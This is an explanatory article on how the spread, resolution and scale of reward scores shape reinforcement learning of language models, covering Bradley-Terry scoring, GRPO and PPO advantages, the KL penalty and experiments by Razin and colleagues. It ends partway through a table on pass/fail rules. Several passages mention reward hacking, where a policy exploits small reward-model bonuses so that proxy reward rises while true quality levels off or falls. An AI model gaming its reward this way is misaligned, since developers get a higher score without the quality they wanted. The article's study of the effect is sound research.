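# How the spread and resolution of reward scores shape what language models learn in reinforcement learning

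## How a reward score becomes a policy update

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a system acts, its results are scored, and an optimiser changes the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate good answers. At that stage the model writes its own answers without a correct one to copy, and the scores are the only guide to what should change.

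Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy* because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward models, rules and judges as sources of scores. Reward models are separate networks trained on preference data. Rules check, for example, that a mathematical answer is right or that code passes its tests. Judges are general language models prompted to grade answers. Whatever its source, the score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the *true quality* that the developer wants. The two can diverge. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

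### From a prompt to changed probabilities

One round of training runs as follows.

1. The trainer draws a prompt from a training set.
2. The current policy writes several answers to it. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the answers differ. Together they form a *group*.
3. A reward model, judge or rule gives each answer a score.
4. The trainer subtracts a *baseline*, an estimate of how well the policy usually does on this prompt. What remains is the answer's *advantage*.
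5. The optimiser adjusts the model's weights, pushing up the probability of answers with a positive advantage and pushing down the rest, each in proportion to the size of its advantage.

The next round starts from the changed policy. The scores affect the weights only through their differences from the baseline, so it matters a great deal what a difference between two scores means.

### What a reward model's scores mean

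Most reward models learn from comparisons. People, or another model, look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that $y$ beats $y'$ to

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

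Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to win. A gap of 1 implies that the higher-scoring answer wins 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 implies 88 percent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the formula by assigning each answer a positive "strength" and setting its chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths combined. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, makes that chance the sigmoid of the score gap.

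Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the collected pairs. If people always preferred one answer to another, this loss would keep widening the gap between the two scores. Where people disagree, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds that they prefer the first answer to the second. Disagreement is common. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and any two contractors agreed on a comparison only about 73 percent of the time.

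The loss contains nothing but differences, and this has an odd consequence. Add a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to a prompt, and each difference stays as it was:

$$\big(r(x,y)+c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y')+c(x)\big) = r(x,y) - r(x,y').$$

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot fix the zero point of the scores, which can differ from prompt to prompt. A score of 2.0 alone therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good. The InstructGPT team shifted the whole reward model so that human-written demonstrations scored zero on average, which sets one overall zero but still leaves each prompt's offset free. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show that these offsets matter when answers to different prompts are ranked together. They pooled answers to many prompts and kept the top-scoring 30 percent. Subtracting a prompt-specific average from the scores didn't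 change the rankings within any prompt, but it lowered the mean helpfulness of the selected answers for all six reward models in their main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

The scale of the scores is less arbitrary than their zero point, because doubling every score turns a predicted 73 percent chance that one answer is preferred into 88 percent, which changes the loss. Real reward models may still get the size of the gaps between scores wrong. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) argues that pairwise training makes the order of two answers more reliable than the distance between them.

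### The policy gradient and the advantage

The update in step 5 follows the *policy gradient*, the direction in which a small change of the weights $\theta$ raises the expected score fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes this answer more probable. The size of the advantage $A$ scales the update, and its sign determines whether the update moves in that direction or the opposite one.

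Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. It subtracts the term $b\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, which equals $b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The baseline may depend on the prompt, but the argument requires that it not depend on the answer being evaluated.

The simplest baseline today is the average score of the group:

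$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j,$$

where $G$ is the number of answers. It also disposes of the unknown constant $c(x)$, which appears in both terms and cancels. Strictly, each answer's own score enters its baseline and breaks the independence condition. The damage is small: *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that the result differs from a proper leave-one-out baseline only by the factor $(G-1)/G$, which the learning rate absorbs.

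In one invented group of eight scores, Group A, four answers are good, two are fair and two are poor, and the mean score is 1.40. In a second, Group B, all eight answers are equally good and the mean is 2.00. The toy policy in this example can give only the eight answers in a group, each with an initial probability of 12.5 percent, and has one adjustable number per answer (its logit). The policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to the answer's advantage. The table shows the result of one step that moves each logit by exactly that advantage.

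| Group A score | Advantage | Probability after | Group B score | Advantage | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 (good) | +0.70 | 20.5% | 2.04 | +0.04 | 13.0% |
| 2.05 (good) | +0.65 | 19.5% | 2.03 | +0.03 | 12.9% |
| 2.00 (good) | +0.60 | 18.6% | 2.02 | +0.02 | 12.7% |
| 1.95 (good) | +0.55 | 17.7% | 2.01 | +0.01 | 12.6% |
| 1.20 (fair) | −0.20 | 8.4% | 1.99 | −0.01 | 12.4% |
| 1.15 (fair) | −0.25 | 7.9% | 1.98 | −0.02 | 12.2% |
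| 0.40 (poor) | −1.00 | 3.8% | 1.97 | −0.03 | 12.1% |
| 0.35 (poor) | −1.05 | 3.6% | 1.96 | −0.04 | 12.0% |

In Group A, the combined probability of the four good answers rises from 50 to 76 percent. In Group B, the probabilities barely change, which is right because there is nothing to learn from that group. But half of Group B's answers still lose some probability. The answer that scored 1.96 is as good as the one that scored 2.04, and it would have gained probability in Group A.

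### PPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Two algorithms dominate, and they differ mainly in the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which InstructGPT used, trains a second network to predict the answer's final score at each token and uses that prediction as the baseline. PPO also limits each update by clipping the ratio of each token's new and old probabilities to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Once a token with a positive advantage becomes more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, its gradient drops to zero until the next batch. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once it becomes less than $1-\varepsilon$ times as likely.

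*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipping but drops the value network. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and uses this as the advantage for every token in the answer. The paper's runs sampled 64 answers per question. One of its arguments for the design is that reward models are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question, so comparing answers within a group matches that training. According to Yang and colleagues, methods without a value network are now the default. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses a typical recent set-up, with eight answers per prompt. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

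A third ingredient holds the policy near its starting point. The full objective is usually

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the policy before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. It is zero while the policy stands still and grows as it moves away. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. InstructGPT used this *KL penalty* to mitigate over-optimisation of the reward model, that is, to stop the policy from raising the proxy at the expense of true quality. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss and leaves the advantages alone.

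Lambert reports that many developers turn off the penalty when they train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, though *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* keeps its coefficient $\beta$ at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*.

### Accuracy, spread, resolution and scale

People often call a reward model "good" or "informative" without saying which of several properties they mean. Four of them come apart.

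Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define a reward model's *accuracy* as the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as their true quality. Accuracy does not depend on the size of the score difference.

*Spread*, or reward variance, is the variance of the scores of answers sampled from the current policy for one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn independently from the policy. Spread therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy, and the same reward model can produce a large spread for one policy and almost none for another.

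*Resolution* is how finely the scores distinguish between answers. A judge that gives only whole-number scores out of five has low resolution, and so does a reward model whose scores vary randomly by more than the differences between the answers' scores.

*Scale* is the unit of the scores. Multiplying all of them by a constant changes the scale and keeps the order.

Suppose a policy gives four answers equally often. From best to worst, they score 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the scorer can record scores in steps of 0.1. Each later row of the table changes one property of this case.

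| What changes | Scores, best to worst | Pairs in the right order | Variance (in squared units) | Smallest step (in units) | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 of 6 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Accuracy: the top two scores swap | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 5 of 6 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spread: the policy now gives the best answer 97% of the time and each other one 1% | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 of 6 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 1 |
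| Resolution: the scorer rounds to whole points | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 of 6 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale: every score times ten | 30, 20, 10, 0 | 6 of 6 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 10 |

In the resolution row, the four scores remain distinct after rounding, but a fifth answer worth 2.4 would now tie with the one worth 2. In the scale row, the variance stays the same only when measured in the new unit. The raw figure rises a hundredfold, from 1.25 to 125, because multiplying rewards by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$. Razin and colleagues therefore normalise reward models before comparing their spread.

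The scale of the scores also matters in training. With plain mean-centred advantages, scores ten times larger give advantages ten times larger. In the penalised objective, multiplying the rewards by ten shifts the balance between reward and KL penalty exactly as dividing $\beta$ by ten would, so a change of unit can weaken the penalty's relative effect even when $\beta$ stays the same.

### Two kinds of variance

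Reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are, is easily confused with the *variance of gradient estimates*, the more common meaning of "variance" in reinforcement learning. The trainer estimates the policy gradient from a few sampled answers, and the variance of gradient estimates measures how much that estimate would change from one sample to another. This variation is unwelcome noise in the update, whereas some reward variance is necessary for any reward-driven update.

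*ABC* (2026), a paper on reducing gradient noise, gives an example in which the reward variance differs from the variance of the gradient estimate. A policy has two possible answers with rewards 0 and 1, gives the better one with probability $p$, and learns from one sampled answer at a time. In this example, the reward variance and the expected gradient both equal $p(1-p)$. With the expected reward $p$ as the baseline, the gradient estimate has variance $p(1-p)(1-2p)^2$.

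At $p = 0.5$, the reward variance is at its highest, 0.25, but the gradient estimate has no variance. If the policy gives the better answer, the advantage is +0.5 and the update makes that answer more likely. The worse answer has an advantage of −0.5 and is made less likely, which is the same update because there are only two answers.

A baseline can also increase the variance of the estimate. Without one, the variance is $p(1-p)^3$, which is smaller than the variance with the baseline whenever $p$ exceeds two thirds. At $p = 0.9$, the baseline makes the variance 64 times as large.

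### When a gap is a signal

The scores in Group A have a variance of 0.47, about 630 times the 0.00075 in Group B. Nearly all of Group A's variance comes from score differences between good, fair and poor answers, so updating the policy toward the higher-scoring answers improves it.

But Group A also has gaps within its levels. If its four good answers are equally good, the 0.15 gap between their highest and lowest scores is an error, nearly twice the full range of Group B. In the toy update above, this error left one good answer at 20.5 percent and another at 17.7. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that variance in scores helps when the answers differ in quality and harms when they don't. They add that such errors do not simply average out over many updates, because a reward model may give small bonuses for features that the policy can learn to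 produce.

A strictly accurate reward model gives two equally good answers the same score. The model that scored Group B gives different scores to the two answers in all 28 pairs. Ordinary tests of reward models tend to miss this error because they mostly use pairs in which one answer is better.

The update rule has no access to true quality, so it treats a score gap of 0.04 the same way whether the gap reflects a real difference in quality or a scoring error that the policy could exploit. Any method that enlarges small gaps so that the policy can learn from them also enlarges the mistaken ones.

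## Why a narrow spread of scores slows learning

A policy learns by moving probability from some answers to others. If the answers it is likely to give have nearly the same score, such a move barely changes the expected reward, so the policy gradient is small and training is slow. This can happen even when the scores put every answer in the right order.

### A policy with two answers

Take again a policy with two possible answers that gives the better one with probability $p$, but let that answer score $D$ points more than the other instead of 1. Let $z$ be the difference between the two answers' logits, so that $p = \sigma(z)$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$, and the expected reward $J$ grows by $D$ for each unit of $p$. Therefore

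$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)\,D, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r) = p(1-p)\,D^2.$$

The gradient can be small because $D$ is small, or because $p$ is close to 0 or 1. The table compares three cases. In all of them the better answer has a true quality of 1 and the worse one 0, whatever their scores, so the policy's expected true quality is $p$. The last column gives the time $p$ takes to rise by 0.4 if training moves both logits smoothly along the gradient, which makes $p$ grow at the rate $2D\,p^2(1-p)^2$. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

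| $p$ at the start | Score gap $D$ | Gradient | Variance | Time to gain 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | 664 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 53 |

With $D = 0.01$, the policy gives both answers equally often, but their scores barely differ, so learning takes a hundred times as long. With $p = 0.01$, the scores differ clearly, but the policy almost never gives the better answer. Learning then starts slowly and speeds up, with 42 of the 53 units of time spent raising $p$ from 1 to 5 percent. The gradient is small in both cases, but the remedy is different scores in the first case and a different starting policy in the second.

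With a KL penalty, a narrow spread also limits how far training moves the policy. The policy that maximises the penalised objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one, which shifts $z$ by $D/\beta$. With $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a gap of 1 shifts $z$ by 20, so the policy ends up giving the better answer practically every time. A gap of 0.01 shifts $z$ by 0.2, so the policy ends up giving the better answer 55 percent of the time, however long training lasts.

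For small shifts, the expected score rises by about $p(1-p)D^2/\beta$, which is the reward variance divided by $\beta$. *Learning from Failures* (2026) tested a relation of this form in small simulated problems, estimating the variance from 128 sampled actions per context. The gain over a supervised policy tracked the variance divided by $\lambda$, which plays the role of $\beta$ in that paper.

### Vanishing gradients in language models

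The link between variance and gradient also holds for policies that write answers token by token. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for rewards between −1 and 1,

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,K\,\mathrm{SD}(r)^{2/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $\mathrm{SD}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards for this prompt, and $K$ measures how strongly the logits respond to a change in the weights.

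The proof splits the answers by how far their rewards are from the average. Answers with rewards within $c$ of the average add at most $2LKc$ to the gradient, because moving probability among them changes the expected reward little. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining answers have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{Var}/c^2$, so they add at most $4LK\,\mathrm{Var}/c^2$. Setting $c = \mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$ makes the sum $6LK\,\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$, which is the bound above.

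The average reward does not appear in the result, so a policy whose likely answers are all bad gets as little gradient as one whose likely answers are all excellent. The result also applies to PPO, because its clipped objective has the same gradient as the plain one at the start of each iteration.

Razin and colleagues tested for this effect in two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets had many prompts with almost no spread and a low average reward. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a passage, and ToTTo, which asks for a one-sentence description of a table, the pretrained model often just continued the input text, so its likely outputs were all about equally bad, much as in the case with $p = 0.01$. Rewards changed more during reinforcement learning on prompts with a larger initial standard deviation,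 with correlations of 0.48 and 0.46 on the two datasets. Under supervised training on reference answers, the correlations were 0.05 and 0.16.

Those correlations might reflect poor exploration, since a trainer that samples only a few answers may miss the good ones. The team therefore built classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several labels, then rewarded only one label, which for some examples was not among those the model had learned. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training did so quickly. They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to $1/\mathrm{SD}^2$, while supervised training needs time at most on the order of $\ln(1/\mathrm{SD})$.

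Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so prompts with little spread still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. A higher learning rate doesn't correct this imbalance either. On NarrativeQA, reinforcement learning with default settings reached a training reward of 0.10. Nine variants with higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures or a bonus for randomness all did worse, between 0.01 and 0.08. Adding a supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54. With only 40 percent of the usual supervised steps on 1 percent of the labelled prompts, the policy still reached 96 percent of the reward that followed a full phase.

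In the two-answer example, the supervised phase raises $p$ but does not change the scores, so it cannot help when learning is slow because the scorer gives the two answers nearly the same score.

### A lower bound on training time

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might soon grow. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues ruled this out for as long as a certain minimum time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the expected reward for a prompt has risen by $\gamma$, and let $\overline{\mathrm{Var}}$ be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Then

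$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{C}{8L^2K^2}\;\overline{\mathrm{Var}}^{\,-1/3}, \qquad C = \min\big\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\big\}.$$

The bound depends on the variance of the proxy reward, but it limits gains in any reward, including true quality, because a policy that has barely changed cannot have become much better by any measure.

The proof bounds how fast the variance can grow. The variance changes only as the policy moves, and the gradient, which is at most a constant times $\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$, limits how fast the policy moves. The variance therefore grows no faster than $24L^2K^2\,\mathrm{Var}^{4/3}$. Solving this inequality shows that the variance and the gradient stay bounded until about time $1/(8L^2K^2\,\overline{\mathrm{Var}}^{\,1/3})$, which explains the exponent of −1/3. The proof also shows that the KL penalty, which starts at zero, does not invalidate this result during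 that period.

The theorem makes two idealisations. It assumes *gradient flow*, the limit of infinitely small learning steps, and it assumes that the trainer knows the exact gradient. Real training takes finite steps along a noisy estimate from a few samples, usually with Adam. Some further results need a *tabular* policy, in which every complete answer has its own logit for each prompt, as in the toy examples here. For such a policy the bound becomes

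$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{2N\,(1-e^{-\gamma/2})}{\mathrm{SD}(r)},$$

where $N$ is the number of training prompts and $\mathrm{SD}(r)$ refers to the one prompt in question. Averaging over prompts is unnecessary here because training on one prompt no longer affects the others.

The tabular bound applies directly to the three two-answer cases. It gives minimum times of 0.7, 73 and 3.6, while the actual times were 6.6, 664 and 53, between 9 and 15 times as long. A wide spread of scores removes one obstacle to learning but doesn't guarantee a good result. If the scorer preferred the worse answer by the same margin, the variance and the bound would stay the same, but true quality would only fall.

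For language models the general bound is looser still. The experiments in the same paper allowed answers of up to 512 tokens, which makes $8L^2$ about two million, so the formula cannot predict how many training steps are needed. It does show that the minimum time rises as the variance falls, but slowly. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the minimum time only tenfold.

*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models that reason about images and text, analyzes REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. It derives a minimum expected improvement that grows in proportion to the reward variance. In the two-answer case, a small step along the gradient raises the expected score by the learning rate times $2p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}$. This gives a minimum proportional to the variance only if the factor $2p(1-p)$, which depends only on the policy, stays above some positive constant. *MMR1* bounds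 the corresponding factor from below by a constant that depends on the model. The improvement is in the training score, and true quality may not improve with it.

### Accuracy without speed

More accurate reward models do not always produce better policies. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models of three sizes to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. They built reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and trained them by different amounts to vary their accuracy. The relevance models ranged from 49 to 69 percent accuracy. The best policies came from moderately accurate reward models.

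Spread explains at most part of this. The reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. Chen and colleagues mostly suggest overfitting as the explanation. The evidence is also noisy, because they measured policy quality with three other reward models, which were 70 to 78 percent accurate.

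Razin and colleagues showed mathematically that training can be slower with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly than with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. Suppose the first model's scores all lie within $1/T$ of one another. Their variance is at most $1/T^2$, so by the tabular bound the time to any fixed gain grows at least in proportion to $T$, which can be arbitrarily large. The second model gives one good answer a score of 1 and all the others scores near zero, in the reverse of their true order. If the KL penalty is small enough, the time to the same gain is at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(y)$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is the initial probability of the good answer.

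The part of this result about slow training applies to language models more easily than the part about fast training, because any particular long answer has a tiny probability. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem does not imply that accuracy is harmful.

Narrowing the spread of Group A's scores from the earlier example slows learning, even though the order of the answers stays the same. If each score's distance from the mean is divided by 25, the good answers score 1.428, 1.426, 1.424 and 1.422, the fair ones 1.392 and 1.390, and the poor ones 1.360 and 1.358. The variance drops to that of Group B, whose answers are all equally good. The toy update that raised the combined probability of the good answers from 50 to 76 percent now raises it from 50 to only 51.2 percent.

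With exact gradients, multiplying the scores by 25 would fix this. With sampled answers, it is less certain to help, because a weak gradient may already be smaller than the noise in its estimate, and multiplying the scores enlarges both. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, rescaling the rewards did not change the trends.

Accuracy matters more when the policy isn't updated, as in *best-of-N sampling*, where the policy generates $N$ answers and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores affects which answer is chosen, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however close together its scores are.

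### A test with six reward models

To separate the effects of accuracy and spread in experiments, Razin and colleagues treated the scores of ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the true quality of each answer. Their policy was the language model Pythia-2.8B, after supervised training on the instruction dataset AlpacaFarm. They took prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used 80 percent of it to train reward models and the rest for reinforcement learning.

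Five reward models differed only in their training pairs. For 100, 75, 50, 25 or 0 percent of the prompts, the pairs were *on-policy*, meaning that the initial policy generated both answers. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This preserves the ranking of answers to each prompt but nearly erases the gaps between their scores on that half.

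The team put all the reward models on one scale by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 answers to 500 prompts. The sixth model shrinks the scores on only half of the prompts because this normalisation would have undone a uniform shrinkage. Because the scores are normalised, a variance of 0.63 in the table means that about 63 percent of a model's score variation came from differences between answers to the same prompt, and the rest from differences between prompts.

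| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The team trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method with a leave-one-out baseline, using two answers per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.05. Training ran for six epochs, each covering half of the prompts, and the team repeated every run three times.

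The compressed model raised true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised true reward more than training on ArmoRM directly, which fits the theory because ArmoRM's scores had less spread than those of any of the five trained reward models. The advantage did not last, because with longer training on a proxy, true reward levelled off sooner and could decline. Razin and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

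After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in proxy reward and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly with the gain in true reward, at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with both gains.

These are correlations across six reward models. The team designed one of them, the compressed model, to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so including it lowers the correlations for accuracy by construction. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise and fall together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The evidence that spread is a separate cause therefore depends heavily on the compressed model.

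Four repeats with the smaller Pythia-1B preserved the link to proxy reward but weakened the link to true reward.

| Policy and set-up | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and true gain | Variance plus accuracy, and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, supervised training on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, a different reward model as true quality | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
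| Pythia-1B, a different normalisation | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |

The figures after supervised training on UltraFeedback may be low because the five trained reward models had similar variances, all between 0.69 and 0.76, which left too little variation to show a strong correlation.

The last row is harder to explain. For that row, the team divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance within prompts. This gave every model the same average spread during training, and therefore the same minimum time under the theorem. Yet the variance measured under the old normalisation still correlated with proxy gain at 0.94. Something else about these reward models, perhaps how their spread was distributed over prompts, must have contributed.

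In all five set-ups, reward variance predicts how fast the proxy reward rises much better than it predicts how much the policy improves. The source of the variance matters, as Viswanathan and colleagues stress in their work on equally good answers.

### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Because the spread of scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model, changing the policy can change which reward model works best. Razin and colleagues prove this with two reward models, each of which gives a score of 1 to a different good answer and −1 to everything else. A policy that often gives the first answer and almost never the second learns fast from the reward model that scores the first answer 1 and arbitrarily slowly from the other. The reverse is true for a policy that often gives the second answer and almost never the first. Both policies start with the same expected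 true quality.

The team then tested four public reward models. The models' scores on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark, were 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, 88.4 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B, 74.5 for RM-Tulu-V2-8B and 65.4 for RM-Gemma-2B. The team used each model to train three policies of about a billion parameters for two epochs, again treating ArmoRM's scores as true quality. Each table cell gives the reward variance under the initial policy, followed by the gain in true reward.

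| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.53; +0.148 | 0.56; +0.278 | 0.32; **+0.124** |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.41; **+0.176** | 0.50; +0.280 | 0.26; +0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.54; +0.173 | 0.60; **+0.320** | 0.30; +0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.55; +0.108 | 0.64; +0.274 | 0.34; +0.101 |

Each policy had a different best reward model, although on Pythia-1B the gap between the top two was within the variation between runs. The pattern was weaker for policies of about three billion parameters, where GRM-Llama-3.2-3B came first all three times, once by a margin too small to mean much.

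RM-Gemma-2B had the widest spread of scores and produced the largest gain in proxy reward for every policy. But it improved true reward the least on two of the three policies and nearly the least on the third. On Llama-3.2-1B, true reward rose less with RM-Gemma-2B than with RM-Tulu-V2-8B, although proxy reward rose by 0.90 with the former and 0.74 with the latter. RM-Gemma-2B was also the least accurate of the four reward models on the policies' own answers, at 64 to 68 percent. On Pythia-1B, the reward model with the narrowest spread did best, both with RLOO and when the team replaced it with GRPO.

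The spread also depended on the policy. On the Instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B, which its developer had tuned to follow instructions, the scores from all four reward models had roughly half the variance that they had on the version with only supervised training on UltraFeedback. This is probably because a heavily tuned model gives more similar answers to the same prompt. A reward model chosen using an early version of a policy may therefore separate a later version's answers much less well.

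A fixed benchmark is a limited guide to how well a reward model will work in reinforcement learning. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to RewardBench, strongly predict how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, *RewardBench 2* found that it also matters whether the reward model and the policy come from the same model family. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much poorer guide to training results than accuracy on prompts from the training set. Across language models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with improvement.

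Even a measurement on the right policy goes out of date, because training changes the policy. In the two-answer case, the variance shrinks toward zero as $p$ approaches 1. This is a problem only if better answers exist that the policy rarely tries. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) therefore uses the variance of rewards across the current policy's answers as a sign of whether the policy can still learn from a prompt, and adapts the prompts as the policy changes.

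## Ties and saturation in scores from judges, rubrics and rules

When a scorer gives a good answer and a fair one the same score, no later rescaling or ranking of the scores can separate them, though it could if the scores differed even slightly. Such ties occur when a rule only passes or fails an answer, when a judge gives most answers the top mark, when the policy has learned to satisfy every item of a rubric (a list of grading criteria), and when a number format rounds nearby scores to the same value.

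*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss in two ways. The *tie rate* is the share of answer pairs in a group that have identical scores. In a *uniform group*, every answer has the same score, so all advantages are zero. In the paper's example, six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The six answers at 0.8 form 15 of the group's 28 pairs, so the tie rate is 53.6 percent. The group is not uniform, though. Its mean is 0.675, which gives the top six answers an advantage of +0.125 each and the others −0.075 and −0.675. The update mostly pushes down the worst answer and treats the top six alike.

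Some ties are correct. For example, all eight answers in Group B should tie. A tie does harm only when it hides a difference the developer cares about, and the tie rate doesn't distinguish harmful ties from harmless ones.

### Pass/fail rules

Suppose a rule passes every answer in Group A that scored above 1 and fails the rest. The four good and two fair answers get 1, the two poor ones get 0, and 16 of the 28 pairs tie. All six passing answers have an advantage of +0.25. The fair answers, whose advantages were negative under the original scores, are now reinforced as strongly as the good ones.

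A rule can also leave a group with no signal at all. If each answer passes independently with probability $p$, all $G$ answers in a group pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Therefore

$$P(\text{uniform}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

For $p = 0.9$ and $G = 8$ this is 43 percent. The expected tie rate is the probability that two answers both pass or both fail, $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which does not depend on the size of the group.

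| $p$ | Uniform, $G=4$ | Uniform, $G=8$ | Uniform, $G=16$ | Uniform, $G=64$ | Expected tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 50% |
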